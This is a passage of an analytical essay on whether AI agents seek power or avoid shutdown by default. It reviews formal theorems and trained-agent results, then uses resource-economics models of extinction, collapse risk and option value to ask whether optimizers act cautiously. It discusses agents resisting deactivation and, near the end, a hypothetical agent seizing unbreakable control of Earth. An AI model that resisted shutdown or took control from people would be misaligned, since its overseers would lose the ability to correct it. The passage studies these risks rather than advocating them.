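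In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow questions how much we can learn about survival from such results. Gallow shows that a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires, making a single choice between any two acts, is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the three-quarters figure in the two-door example. An agent choosing directly between shutdown and any one of the other end states would also be equally likely to prefer either, and the junction is more likely to be chosen only because it gives access to three of them.

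Gallow does find a bias in sequences of choices. In one example, the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's different prize. It will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be its favorite. This is like the one-way street, except that parking is permanent. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but waiting preserves more options than taking the prize, whereas driving on preserved fewer than staying put. So we can't tell whether an agent is drawn to power just by observing that it moves on.

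A bias towards more choices is also different from a bias towards survival, and can lead an agent to risk its own destruction. In Gallow's example, an agent playing Russian roulette can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the agent settles on a complete plan at the start, only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with pulling the trigger. An agent with randomly selected desires is therefore much more likely to pull the trigger. The example is artificial, since people who survive real dangers rarely gain extra choices by doing so.

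*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals. It defines an agent's power as the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that offers everything another does and more. If that option extends the range of possible outcome distributions in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival usually counts as an increase in power, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed.

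However, Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, so they lose nothing by waiting. The forest agent earns income at every step and would lose 0.9 by keeping the option to clear for one more step, so it gives up the option at once. Tarsney also proves that many choices can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals, because each one opens some possibilities and closes others. The prediction is more useful for agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

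### Caution for the agent, control over others

If people can switch an agent off, shutdown is one of its dead ends, and avoiding shutdown may mean taking control away from people. Turner and colleagues write that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say the connection between seeking power and disempowering others is not yet formally understood.

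The two-door model contains no other agents, so the theorem can't show how far an agent would go to gain power. This is the main objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent won't necessarily pursue it, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

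This is a good objection to treating the power-seeking theorems as a proof of catastrophe, but it has less force when an agent's objective omits what other people value. The would-be bank robber holds back because of competing values, and omitted values have no weight in the agent's objective. Thorstad doubts that capable systems will have goals with gaps this serious, partly because language models show a good understanding of human morality. No theorem about optimal policies can settle this, because it depends on how the systems are trained.

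### From optimal policies to trained ones

The swapping argument doesn't require perfect optimization. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to any system that is retargetable, meaning that rearranging the rewards of the outcomes can redirect its choices. This covers many decision procedures, including all that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. But training favors goals that fit the feedback the agent received, rather than selecting goals by shuffling rewards at random.

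Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this problem by considering only goals under which the agent's behavior during training was optimal. Many goals can meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, for example, if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training data equally well. Agents trained this way have run past the coin when the designers later placed it elsewhere.

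Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so swapping their rewards leaves the goal consistent with the training data. If shutdown is optimal under one such goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes carrying on better, because the agent then collects the high reward repeatedly instead of once. With n suitable states to revisit, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For n = 3, this is again three quarters. A higher discount factor can only increase n, so this lower bound can only rise as the agent becomes more far-sighted.

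The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, and that rewards are never negative. It also requires a finite environment, a high discount factor, and a complete break between the training states and the new ones. The random choice seems the hardest assumption to defend, because training methods may favor some compatible goals over others. Under this assumption, a goal that values obedience in new situations counts as only one among many.

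It is still uncertain whether the theorems apply to trained systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarizes these results, treats it as an open empirical question whether frontier AI systems internally represent shutdown as having negative value. It also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not generally optimize reward, a warning that applies to the power-seeking theorems too.

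## Does the risk of irreversible collapse make the best policy more careful?

The forest agent can lose its forest only by choosing to clear it. In many environments, an agent's choices affect only the probability of an irreversible loss, as pumping hard does at the village well. An optimizer that knows this probability will take it into account, but won't always be more careful as a result. Resource economists have worked out when it will be, mostly for fisheries, forests and the climate.

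### A delivery robot and a crowd

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot, which ends all future deliveries. The safe route avoids the crowd but takes 20 steps. A successful trip therefore earns 90 points on the direct route and 80 on the safe one.

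Suppose the robot makes one trip a day, with a discount factor of b per trip. If it always takes the direct route, its value V satisfies V = 0.99(90 + bV), because the robot gets today's reward and makes later trips only if it survives today's trip. So V = 89.1/(1 − 0.99b). If it always takes the safe route, its value is 80/(1 − b).

| Discount factor b | Direct route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
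| 0.5 | 176 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 817 | 800 |
| 0.95 | 1,497 | 1,600 |
| 0.99 | 4,477 | 8,000 |

The safe route is better once b exceeds about 0.92. Baumann and colleagues use the robot to show that per-trip averages can mislead, as part of their argument for judging agents by how they fare in one long run. But an agent that maximizes ordinary expected reward already takes the safe route if it is patient enough.

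How patient the robot must be to prefer the safe route depends on how often it travels. If it sets off again as soon as it finishes a trip, the direct route allows twice as many deliveries in the same time. The robot then prefers the safe route only if its discount factor is above about 0.9992 per time step, so even 0.999 is too low. Discounting can easily make an agent take risks with its own survival. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward loses half its weight every 69 steps, so if each step lasts a second, a disaster an hour away has practically no weight.

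A risk that an agent can't avoid gives it less reason to be careful, because the risk has the same effect as discounting the future more heavily. Suppose there is also a 10% chance after each trip that the delivery company closes, whichever route the robot took. The robot should multiply the value of its future by 0.9b instead of b. This is below 0.92 for every possible b, so the robot goes through the crowd however patient it is.

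### When extinction is the best policy

Unlike the robot, which never gains from its own destruction, a manager can gain from destroying a resource. In 1973, Colin Clark showed that a sole owner of an animal species, even without competitors, might maximize profit by harvesting it to extinction. Fish left in the sea, for example, are an investment whose return is the growth they add to the stock. If the interest rate is higher than the stock's growth rate at every stock size, the owner does better to sell all the fish and invest the money.

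For example, suppose a full stock sells for 1, and a stock of size s adds 0.04s(1 − s) a year, so it grows by at most 4% a year when small and more slowly as it gets crowded. The interest rate is 5%. Selling half the stock and harvesting the growth of the other half forever is worth 0.5 + 0.01/0.05, or 0.7. Selling everything at once is worth 1, so the owner chooses extinction even knowing that it is irreversible.

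Clark's result assumes that profit is proportional to the catch. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, drops this assumption and finds two situations in which extinction is still the best policy. In the first, the discount rate exceeds the species' maximum growth rate and the stock starts small. If the stock starts large, the best policy may preserve the species at the same discount rate.

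In the second, the species has a minimum viable population, below which it dies out. A stock only slightly above this minimum grows so slowly that the owner would have to wait almost forever for a good catch. Extinction is then more profitable even for a patient owner, one with a low discount rate, provided that catching some of the animals still pays once the stock is below the minimum.

Rising costs can protect a species from extinction, though. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, objects to an earlier model by Vernon Smith in which slow-growing species tend to go extinct. Fish scattered across an ocean get harder to catch as they become rare. If the cost of catching one more fish rises without limit as the stock shrinks, fishing eventually becomes unprofitable and some fish survive. Suppose each worker's catch is proportional to the stock, so that a fish costs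 1/Q to catch when the stock is Q. At a price of 10 per fish, fishing stops by the time the stock falls to 0.1.

This is consistent with Clark, whose conditions for extinction included a price above the unit cost of harvesting even the last animals. Sinn also points out exceptions. Fish that swim in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may stay cheap to catch even when few are left, and a remnant may be too small to survive. The protection also depends on technology. If new equipment cut the cost of catching fish to a tenth, the remnant in the example would shrink to 0.01.

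An owner may also benefit from the living stock. Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, prove that conservation can be the best policy even if the discount rate is above the natural growth rate at every stock size, as long as a larger stock raises returns enough. A larger stock might raise returns by making harvesting cheaper, or because the objective includes a value for preserving the species. In one of their numerical examples, with a discount rate of 47%, the best policy leads to extinction if the stock starts out low or high, and conserves it if it starts in between.

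### Two effects of a hazard

So far, the fish have died out only because the owner caught them, but a stock can also collapse by chance, through a disease or a change in the ecosystem. William Reed developed a way to turn such problems into ones that economists could solve with standard tools. *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, by Reed and Echavarría Heras, extends this method to collapse risks that depend on the stock, the manager's current action and the date.

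In Reed's analysis, the risk of collapse has two opposing effects. It makes the future worth less, so the manager has less reason to leave fish in the sea. For the same reason, a landowner may cut timber earlier if a fire might destroy it. But if a larger stock is less likely to collapse, the manager also has a reason to leave more fish, because doing so reduces the risk.

Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, combine these effects in one condition. A regime shift is a lasting change in how a system behaves. Let s be the stock, G(s) its yearly growth, r the discount rate and λ(s) the hazard rate of a shift. Let V(s) be the value of a stock of size s just after the shift, and let fish sell for 1 per unit. If the manager keeps the stock at s and harvests its growth until the shift, the fishery is worth

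W(s) = (G(s) + λ(s)V(s)) / (r + λ(s))

A manager with a larger stock can sell the surplus immediately for 1 per unit. It is therefore worth leaving another unit in the sea as long as this raises W by more than 1. At the best stock, W′(s) = 1, where the prime means the change per extra unit of stock. Rearranging gives

G′(s) = r + λ(s)(1 − V′(s)) + [λ′(s)/(r + λ(s))] · (G(s) − rV(s))

Polasky and colleagues derive the same condition by dynamic programming. Without a hazard, it reduces to G′(s) = r, the rule behind Clark's result. Extra fish add less growth when the stock is already large, so anything that raises the right side lowers the best stock. The second term acts as extra discounting and so lowers the best stock. If a larger stock lowers the hazard, the third term is negative and raises the best stock, which represents the reward for restraint.

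The effect of the hazard depends on what the shift does to the stock and on whether the manager can influence the shift's probability. For example, let G(s) = s(1 − s) and r = 0.05, so that the best stock without a hazard is 0.475. The hazard is either fixed at 0.2 a year or equal to 0.2(1 − s), which falls as the stock grows. The shift either wipes out the stock or slows its growth to s(1 − s/0.75).

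| What the shift does | Fixed hazard | Hazard that falls as the stock grows |
|---|---|---|
| Wipes out the stock | G′ = r + λ; the best stock falls, here to 0.375 | G′ = r + λ + λ′G/(r + λ); the best stock can rise or fall, here rising to 0.625 |
| Slows growth | G′ = r; the best stock stays at 0.475 | G′ = r + λ′(G − rV)/(r + λ); the best stock rises, here to 0.51 |

A fixed hazard of slower growth doesn't change the best policy, because the manager can wait for the shift and then sell the surplus fish at full price. An extra fish left in the sea keeps its value through the shift, so V′ is 1 and the second term disappears. But if the shift wipes out the stock, the extra fish is lost.

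When the stock can collapse and the manager can influence the hazard, the best stock level depends on how strong that influence is. For example, if the hazard were 0.2(1 − 0.1s), extra fish would barely reduce it. The best stock would be about 0.39, still lower than if there were no risk of collapse.

The manager who keeps the stock at 0.625 is careful, but this only delays the collapse by a few years. The hazard at that stock is 7.5% a year, so the stock lasts about 13 years on average, compared with between 9 and 10 years at 0.475. Collapse is still certain eventually under the best policy, because the hazard stays above zero as long as the manager fishes at all.

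De Zeeuw and Zemel (2012), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, give a similar explanation for why pollution models differ on caution. In some models, the regime shift is a "doomsday" that destroys all value. A fixed hazard is then equivalent to a higher discount rate, so the manager pollutes more beforehand. In their own model, the shift makes each unit of accumulated pollution more harmful, so the manager pollutes less in advance. If the hazard rises steeply with pollution, the manager may even emit less before the shift than after it, because afterward there is no shift left to prevent.

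De Zeeuw and Zemel find that even when a manager knows exactly where the point of no return lies, crossing it is the best policy if it lies at a low enough level of pollution. Staying below such a low threshold would mean giving up most of the benefits of emitting, which is a greater loss than the added damage from crossing it. The manager still emits less from the start than if there were no threshold.

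### Extreme harvests and a moderate stock

The fishery model also shows how an agent can take extreme actions to keep something at a moderate level. Profit is proportional to the harvest, so the best harvest is at one of its limits unless the stock is exactly at its target. If the target is 0.625 and the stock starts at 1, the manager immediately catches 0.375. If the stock starts at 0.3, the manager closes the fishery until the stock has grown to 0.625. Once the stock is at 0.625, the manager harvests 0.234 a year, which equals the stock's growth.

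An observer who saw only the first day might call one of these managers reckless and the other very cautious, but both have the same objective and policy. Polasky and colleagues chose the linear objective to make the problem easier to solve. If the price fell as the catch grew, the manager would spread the adjustment over time, so we can't treat the extreme harvests as a general feature of optimizers.

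### More uncertainty can mean less precaution

In the hazard models, the manager knows the probability of collapse at each stock level. The reply from ignorance concerns an agent that knows less. Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, find that precaution can first rise and then fall as uncertainty increases, so an agent that knows less is not always more careful.

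Brozović and Schlenker's model could describe a lake polluted with phosphorus. Above some threshold, the lake switches to a murky state in which more phosphorus enters the water each year. A manager decides how much pollution to allow, but random inputs also affect whether the lake crosses the threshold. They measure precaution by how far the manager keeps expected pollution below the level that would be best if the manager knew which state the lake would be in.

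If the random inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the threshold is a distance d above the planned level of pollution, precaution is proportional to

(1/σ) · φ(d/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This expression measures how likely the lake is to end up right at the threshold, where a small cut in pollution would make the difference. With d fixed at 1, it equals 0.005 when σ is 0.3, 0.24 when σ is 1, 0.13 when σ is 3 and 0.04 when σ is 10. (In the full model, d also changes as the manager adjusts the plan.) When there is little randomness, the lake is safe anyway. When there is a lot, the manager's choice hardly affects the outcome, and cutting pollution costs more than it is worth.

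The same can happen if the manager doesn't know where the threshold is. A manager who suspects that it is nearby has good reason to cut back, but one who thinks it could be almost anywhere gains little from any particular cut. *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (Brozovic and Schlenker, 2011), the published version of this work, suggests that this helps explain why regulators often disagree about how to respond to uncertainty.

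This threshold is reversible, because the lake can recover. Brozović and Schlenker expect managers to have a stronger reason to avoid crossing an irreversible one, but they also cite work on irreversible catastrophes in which greater risk can reduce precaution. So ignorance alone doesn't make an agent careful, even about things its objective includes. The agent also has to believe that holding back will make enough of a difference, or that it can learn something useful in the meantime.

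### Thresholds that may already lie behind the agent

A hazard rate and an unknown threshold lead to different kinds of caution. If the hazard rate always stays above some positive level, collapse is certain eventually. The manager can prepare for it, but can delay it only if the hazard depends on the stock. If crossing an unknown threshold causes disaster immediately, any level the manager has already reached without disaster is safe. The manager may then stay there forever, since going further is risky and going back gains nothing.

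The effect of crossing a threshold is often delayed. An ice sheet may be past saving for decades before anyone can tell. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a manager who raises a stock, such as carbon dioxide in the air, that may have a threshold at an unknown level. Crossing it triggers a catastrophe that strikes only after a random delay, so the manager never knows whether one is already on its way. Liski and Salanié use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that a catastrophe has been triggered, given that none has struck yet. The legacy is higher if the stock rose recently and quickly, and it declines if the manager stops raising the stock and no catastrophe occurs.

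The legacy can make the manager either more or less careful. Let m(Q) be the gain from raising the stock slightly above Q, and D(Q) the damage if a catastrophe strikes when the stock is at Q. Let h(Q) be the risk of crossing the threshold per unit of increase, given that the manager hasn't crossed it already. If a triggered catastrophe strikes at rate a, the discount rate is r and the legacy is π, a manager who has been raising the stock stops where

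m(Q) = [a/(a + r)] · [(1 − π)h(Q)D(Q) + πD′(Q)]

The right side is the expected cost of a small increase. If the manager hasn't triggered a catastrophe, the cost comes from the risk of triggering one. If the manager has already triggered one that hasn't happened yet, the only cost is the extra damage it will do at a higher stock.

If this extra damage is small, a higher legacy reduces the expected loss and the manager raises the stock further. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In one of their simulations, a planner weighs economic activity against infections in an epidemic that might overwhelm the health system. On the model's scale, the planner stops at 50 infections if a collapse is certainly not on its way, and at 110 if one certainly is. Both levels are far below the 300 that would be best if the health system couldn't collapse, so the danger still makes the planner more careful.

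If damage rises steeply with the stock, a higher legacy has the opposite effect. The planner imposes a lockdown to reduce the harm from a possible collapse. If no collapse occurs, the legacy falls and the planner gradually lets infections rise again, so the caution is temporary. In the long run, infections return to their earlier peak or to the level beyond which further increases would not be worth the risk.

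The fatalist can do far more harm if benefits and damages are proportional to the stock. Liski and Salanié consider a planner who gains a constant amount from each unit of carbon emitted and has no reason to stop except the risk of catastrophe. When this gain is larger than the expected extra damage per unit, the planner emits at the maximum rate. The planner eventually stops completely if the legacy starts below a critical value, but never stops if it starts above that value, which makes the catastrophe certain. Two planners with the same objective and options can therefore end up at opposite extremes because one inherited a more dangerous past.

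### Things outside the objective

When these managers protect the stock, they all do so because it affects their reward. Similarly, the delivery robot avoids the crowd only because someone there might destroy it. If its engineers gave it a shell that removed the 1% risk, and its objective left out injuries to people in its way, it would take the direct route at every discount factor.

Tsur and Zemel's *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation* (1994) studies an omitted variable of this kind. A manager diverts water from a river where an animal species lives, and the species dies out if the water falls below a critical level. The species contributes nothing to the manager's income and affects the manager's decisions only through a penalty for causing its extinction. Tsur and Zemel had real conflicts in mind, such as the one over the Tellico dam in Tennessee, a $100 million project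 that was almost complete when a zoologist discovered a small fish, the snail darter, in the river.

If the penalty is zero, the manager brings the river to the level that would be best if the species didn't exist, whether or not the manager knows the critical level. The species survives only if it happens to need less water than that. Not knowing the critical level makes the manager more careful only if there is a penalty. The manager may then stop at various water levels instead of continuing to a single preferred one.

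When the critical level is known, the penalty has to exceed what the manager would gain by drawing the river down past it. Suppose keeping the water at the critical level earns 90 a year and drawing it down further is worth the equivalent of 100 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra 10 a year is worth 200, so the manager will spare the species only if the penalty is above 200. Protecting a species that needs more water takes a larger penalty, because the manager gives up more to spare it.

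An omitted variable can also get some protection without a penalty if losing it would threaten the reward. Suppose a mangrove swamp shelters young fish, and clearing it would raise the fishery's annual risk of collapse from 5% to 10%. With a harvest of 0.25 a year and a discount rate of 5%, the fishery is worth 0.25/0.10, or 2.5, with the mangroves and 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67, without them. The manager would refuse any offer for the land below 0.83. At a discount rate of 1%, that minimum would rise to about 1.9. But if a hatchery could shelter the young fish equally well for 0.2, even the more patient manager would clear the mangroves for any offer above 0.2.

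## Does the chance to learn first favour waiting?

Most of the managers in the hazard models act on what they already know. An agent that expects to know more later has another reason to hold back, because an irreversible action today would prevent it from using that knowledge to choose better. Economists call the resulting tendency to commit less now the irreversibility effect. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in a 1974 study of environmental preservation, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. It is the closest thing in economics to a proof of the reply from ignorance, but its conditions are narrower than they first appear.

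### Waiting to find out what a site is worth

Suppose an agent can permanently develop a site for a payoff of 20 now or 18 later. Preserving the site instead will turn out to be worth either 0 or 30, with equal probability, and the agent will learn which before its later chance to develop.

| Plan | If preservation is worth 0 | If preservation is worth 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
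| Never develop | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Wait, then choose without learning anything | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 18 | 30 | 24 |

The agent should wait, because waiting is worth 24 and developing now gains only 5. It would still wait if later development yielded only 11. A simple cost-benefit analysis favours developing now because it compares only the first two rows.

The quasi-option value is the value of learning to an agent that has put off development. Here it is 24 − 18, or 6. It also equals the expected loss from not being able to learn. Half the time, an agent that can't learn gets 18 from developing a site that would have been worth 30 undeveloped, so it loses 12 half the time, or 6 on average. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, treats this value as a tax. If an agent ignored the prospect of learning, a tax of 6 on early development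 would lead it to the right choice.

Finance uses a different measure, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized. It is the value of the agent's best choice when it may postpone and learn, minus the value of its best choice when it must decide now or never. In the example, this is 24 − 20, or 4. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that the quasi-option value measures what learning is worth given that the agent preserves the site for now, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures the net gain from postponing given that the agent will learn.

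A positive Dixit-Pindyck value is enough to justify waiting, but a positive quasi-option value isn't. If later development yielded only 4, for example, waiting would be worth 17 with learning and 15 without it, so the quasi-option value would be 2. The agent should still develop now for 20, and the Dixit-Pindyck value would be zero.

The quasi-option value can also exceed the amount that the prospect of learning adds to the agent's overall payoff. In this example the quasi-option value is 6, but learning adds only 4, because without that prospect the agent would develop now and get 20. *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that the two quantities are distinct, and that the value of information in the whole decision problem bounds the option value, in this example from below.

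### Epstein's condition

An agent can often develop part of a site, and what it does today may change its later payoffs as well as its later options. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general condition for such problems. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, state it as follows. The agent chooses a, learns something about an unknown x, and then chooses b. If it holds beliefs p about x when it makes the second choice, the most it can expect is

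j(a, p) = max over b of Σₓ p(x) U(x, a, b)

Let j′(a, p) be the slope of j in a, which is how much a little more of a is worth to an agent with beliefs p. Better information reduces the best a if this slope is concave in p and increases it if the slope is convex in p.

We can see what the curvature means by letting a be the share of the site that the agent develops now and p the probability that preservation is worth 30. Then

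j(a, p) = 20a + (1 − a) · max(18, 30p)

and the slope is 20 − max(18, 30p). At p = 0.5, the slope is 2, so an agent that will learn nothing more should develop everything. News moves p up or down but can't change its average in advance. If the agent will learn the truth, p becomes 0 or 1. The slope is then 2 or −10, for an average of −4, and the agent should develop nothing. The fall from 2 to −4 is the quasi-option value of 6.

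The average of a concave function over spread-out beliefs is never higher than its value at the average belief. Epstein's condition for caution means that good news about development raises the value of having committed early by less than bad news lowers it. At the site, good news adds nothing to that value, because the agent could have developed later anyway.

Graham-Tomasi proves a version for partial development that doesn't require checking any curvature in beliefs. Developed land and preserved land each bring diminishing returns, their benefits are the same in both of two periods, and the agent learns the truth before the second. Without learning, the agent develops the amount q that maximises expected benefit per period. With learning, developing more than q in the first period would lower that period's expected benefit. It couldn't raise the second period's, because the agent can develop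 more land then. So the agent develops at most q in the first period, and strictly less if it might learn something that would make it want to undo part of that development. Otherwise, the prospect of learning changes nothing.

The commitment also has to be irreversible in a fairly strict sense. Salanié and Treich consider a firm that buys equipment and can later buy more or sell some at the same price. The prospect of learning does not affect its first purchase. They also replace the ban on reversal with costs that rise smoothly the more the agent changes course. The effect of learning can then go in either direction, depending on details such as how the curvature of those costs changes. They conclude that the results are usually ambiguous. Most real damage can be repaired, but not for free, so this is a problem for the reply from ignorance, which relies on local reversibility.

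### When expected learning makes people less careful

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a substance that may turn out to be harmful after people have consumed it, such as asbestos or the fuels that release carbon dioxide. People consume c₁ in the first period, learn something about the damage x per unit, and then consume c₂. A fraction δ of the first period's amount is still toxic in the second, so total utility is

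u(c₁) + v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))

Better information has two opposing effects on c₁. People who will know more can adapt their later consumption to the danger, so they expect to be better off and worry less about the future, which encourages them to consume more now. But adapting also makes their later exposure to risk depend more on what they learn, and this uncertainty encourages them to consume less now.

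The balance depends on the shape of v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures dislike of risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much a person saves when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues prove that if the risk is small or the damage has only two possible levels, better information reduces early consumption if and only if P is at least 2A. When P is below 2A, people who expect to learn take less precaution now. For a utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ, A is γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w at consumption w, so better information reduces early consumption only if γ is at most 1. Published estimates of γ for people range from 0.1 to 100.

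This result assumes that people can remove the substance later. Gollier and colleagues then forbid removal and compare the two cases in a simulation. The damage is 0.8 or 1.15 with equal probability, and the most informative message they consider changes the probability of severe damage from 50% to either 70% or 30%. Their utility function is (100 + c)^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), which becomes a logarithm when γ is 1.

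| γ | Effect of better information on early consumption if removal is possible | Effect if removal is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls from 10 to 4 | falls from 10 to less than 2 |
| 1 | no change | falls once the news is informative enough |
| 2 | rises | falls over one range of informativeness and rises over another |

Irreversibility encourages caution in every row, but it doesn't always outweigh the other effects. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich write that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty is consistent with the irreversibility effect, but that these other effects leave it with a weak economic basis.

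Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the irreversibility effect. They argue that conditions like P ≥ 2A are sufficient for caution but not necessary, because Gollier and colleagues derive them from Epstein's condition, which is itself only sufficient. They alter a numerical example by Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont so that a similar condition fails but the effect still holds.

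Salanié and Treich, however, state Epstein's condition as "if and only if". The two positions are compatible because the slope must be concave everywhere to guarantee that every possible improvement in information favors caution, but one particular improvement may still favor caution when the slope is concave in some places and convex in others. In the last row of the table, for example, information sometimes reduces consumption even though P is below 2A. The defense doesn't help when the slope is convex everywhere, as it is for a γ of 2 if people can remove the substance, because Epstein's condition then implies less caution.

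Narain and colleagues accept that the effect fails for some savers. Suppose a person saves in one period, learns the rate of return on further saving in the next, and consumes what is left in a third. If the person strongly wants to keep consumption steady over time, the prospect of learning makes them save less in the first period, even though saving is the flexible choice. In the simulations, this result comes from the desire for steadiness, not from risk aversion. An agent that adds up its reward over time has no such desire, so this exception doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer or the pumping agent.

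### Flexibility can mean owning more

Even an agent that adds up its reward may commit more when it expects to learn. Salanié and Treich describe a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers later. For two standard production functions, the firm buys more machines if it expects to learn the price before hiring.

For example, let output be m^(1/4) · h^(1/2), where m is the number of machines and h the hours of work, each costing 1 per unit. The price of output will be 1 or 3 with equal probability, and a firm must make an irreversible purchase of machines before it knows which. If it must also hire before it knows the price, it buys 0.25 units of machinery. If it can hire after learning the price, it buys 0.39 units, or 56% more, because each machine is worth more when the firm can hire more labour at the high price and less at the low one. In this case,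 the chance to learn before hiring increases the irreversible purchase.

Epstein took results like this as violations of the irreversibility effect. Narain and colleagues disagree because they measure flexibility by the range of outputs the firm can produce later. With the example's production function, more machines always widen that range, so the firm that expects to learn chooses the more flexible option. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* similarly finds that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

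Salanié and Treich offer a different explanation. They show that learning favours early choices that make later mistakes more harmful, because an informed agent makes fewer mistakes. On this account, the favoured choices look less flexible.

The effect on omitted variables depends less on how flexibility is defined than on the number of machines. An agent at the site keeps its options open by leaving things alone, but an agent in the factory does so by acquiring equipment, which may take up land that people wanted for something else.

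### Learning by using things up

So far, the news has arrived by itself, but an agent often has to act to get it, as when an oil company drills to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, study an agent that can learn in both ways. It can wait for news, or it can develop part of a natural resource, and the more it develops, the more likely it is to get news. They define the testing value as what learning by developing adds to the agent's expected payoff when it can already learn by waiting.

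Suppose an agent owns a forest, and keeping all of it for now costs 0.2 in lost income. The standing forest will later turn out to be worth either 1, as a source of medicine, or −2, as a fire hazard, with equal probability. If the agent clears nothing now, it has a 50% chance of learning which value is correct before deciding whether to clear it. Each percentage point of the forest it clears now raises that chance by half a percentage point, so clearing 40% raises it to 70%. If the agent doesn't learn the value, it will clear whatever remains, because the average of the two values is negative.

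| Cost of keeping the whole forest now | Share kept if the agent can only wait for news | Share kept if clearing also produces news |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% |

When the agent can learn only by waiting, it keeps either all of the forest or none of it. Good news has a 25% chance of arriving, so each unit of forest the agent keeps is worth 0.25 minus the cost of keeping it, and this value is the same for every unit. When clearing also produces news, each unit the agent keeps makes it slightly less likely to learn what the other units are worth, so it keeps only part of the forest.

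Attanasi and Montesano show that waiting alone leads to these extreme choices throughout their model, except in exact ties. They assume that benefits are proportional to the amount preserved and that the agent is indifferent to risk. Without these assumptions the result can fail, as it does in Graham-Tomasi's model, where diminishing returns lead to partial development. But many artificial agents have objectives that add up units, so the value of waiting is no reason to expect moderation from them. It might lead such an agent to preserve everything at first and then destroy it all after bad news.

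Testing can lead the agent to clear more of the forest or less. In the first row of the table, the agent clears 40% of a forest it would otherwise have left alone, and in the second, it spares 40% of a forest it would otherwise have cleared. Attanasi and Montesano find that if testing is no more likely to produce news than waiting, an agent that can learn from both always preserves at least as much as one that can learn from neither.

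An agent that can learn only by using things up may do more damage than one that can't learn at all. Suppose the bad outcome is −0.5 instead of −2, keeping the forest reduces the gain by 0.2, and no news arrives by itself. An agent with no way to learn keeps the whole forest and has an expected gain of 0.05. If clearing produces news as before, the agent clears 30% of the forest, which raises its expected gain to about 0.06.

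How much land an agent clears as a test depends on how much it can learn from a small clearing. According to Attanasi and Montesano, earlier work by Myrick Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. Under that assumption, the agent either develops fully or clears only the smallest possible patch. If a small clearing reveals little, for example about whether a species will die out, the agent has a reason to clear more.

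### Small trials and giant telescopes

Comments on *AGI is likely to be cautious* extend this point with the example of a telescope that an agent might build from a sizable share of the Earth's resources. One commenter suggests that an agent could also take unbreakable control of the Earth without killing anyone, then have plenty of time to decide whether killing people would be a mistake. This agent would respect the irreversibility effect by putting off the irreversible step of killing people, but people would already have lost control.

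The discussion includes no model of how much an agent would acquire in order to learn. The value of perfect information gives an upper limit. Graham-Tomasi defines it as the difference between what an agent expects if it will know the truth z before it chooses x and what it expects if it must choose first:

E[maxₓ U(x, z)] − maxₓ E[U(x, z)]

At the site, an agent that knew the truth immediately would develop half the time, gaining 20, and preserve the other half, gaining 30, for an average of 25. Without any information it gets 20, so no instrument is worth more than 5 to it. If free information is coming, waiting is already worth 24, and an instrument that reveals the truth immediately adds only 1.

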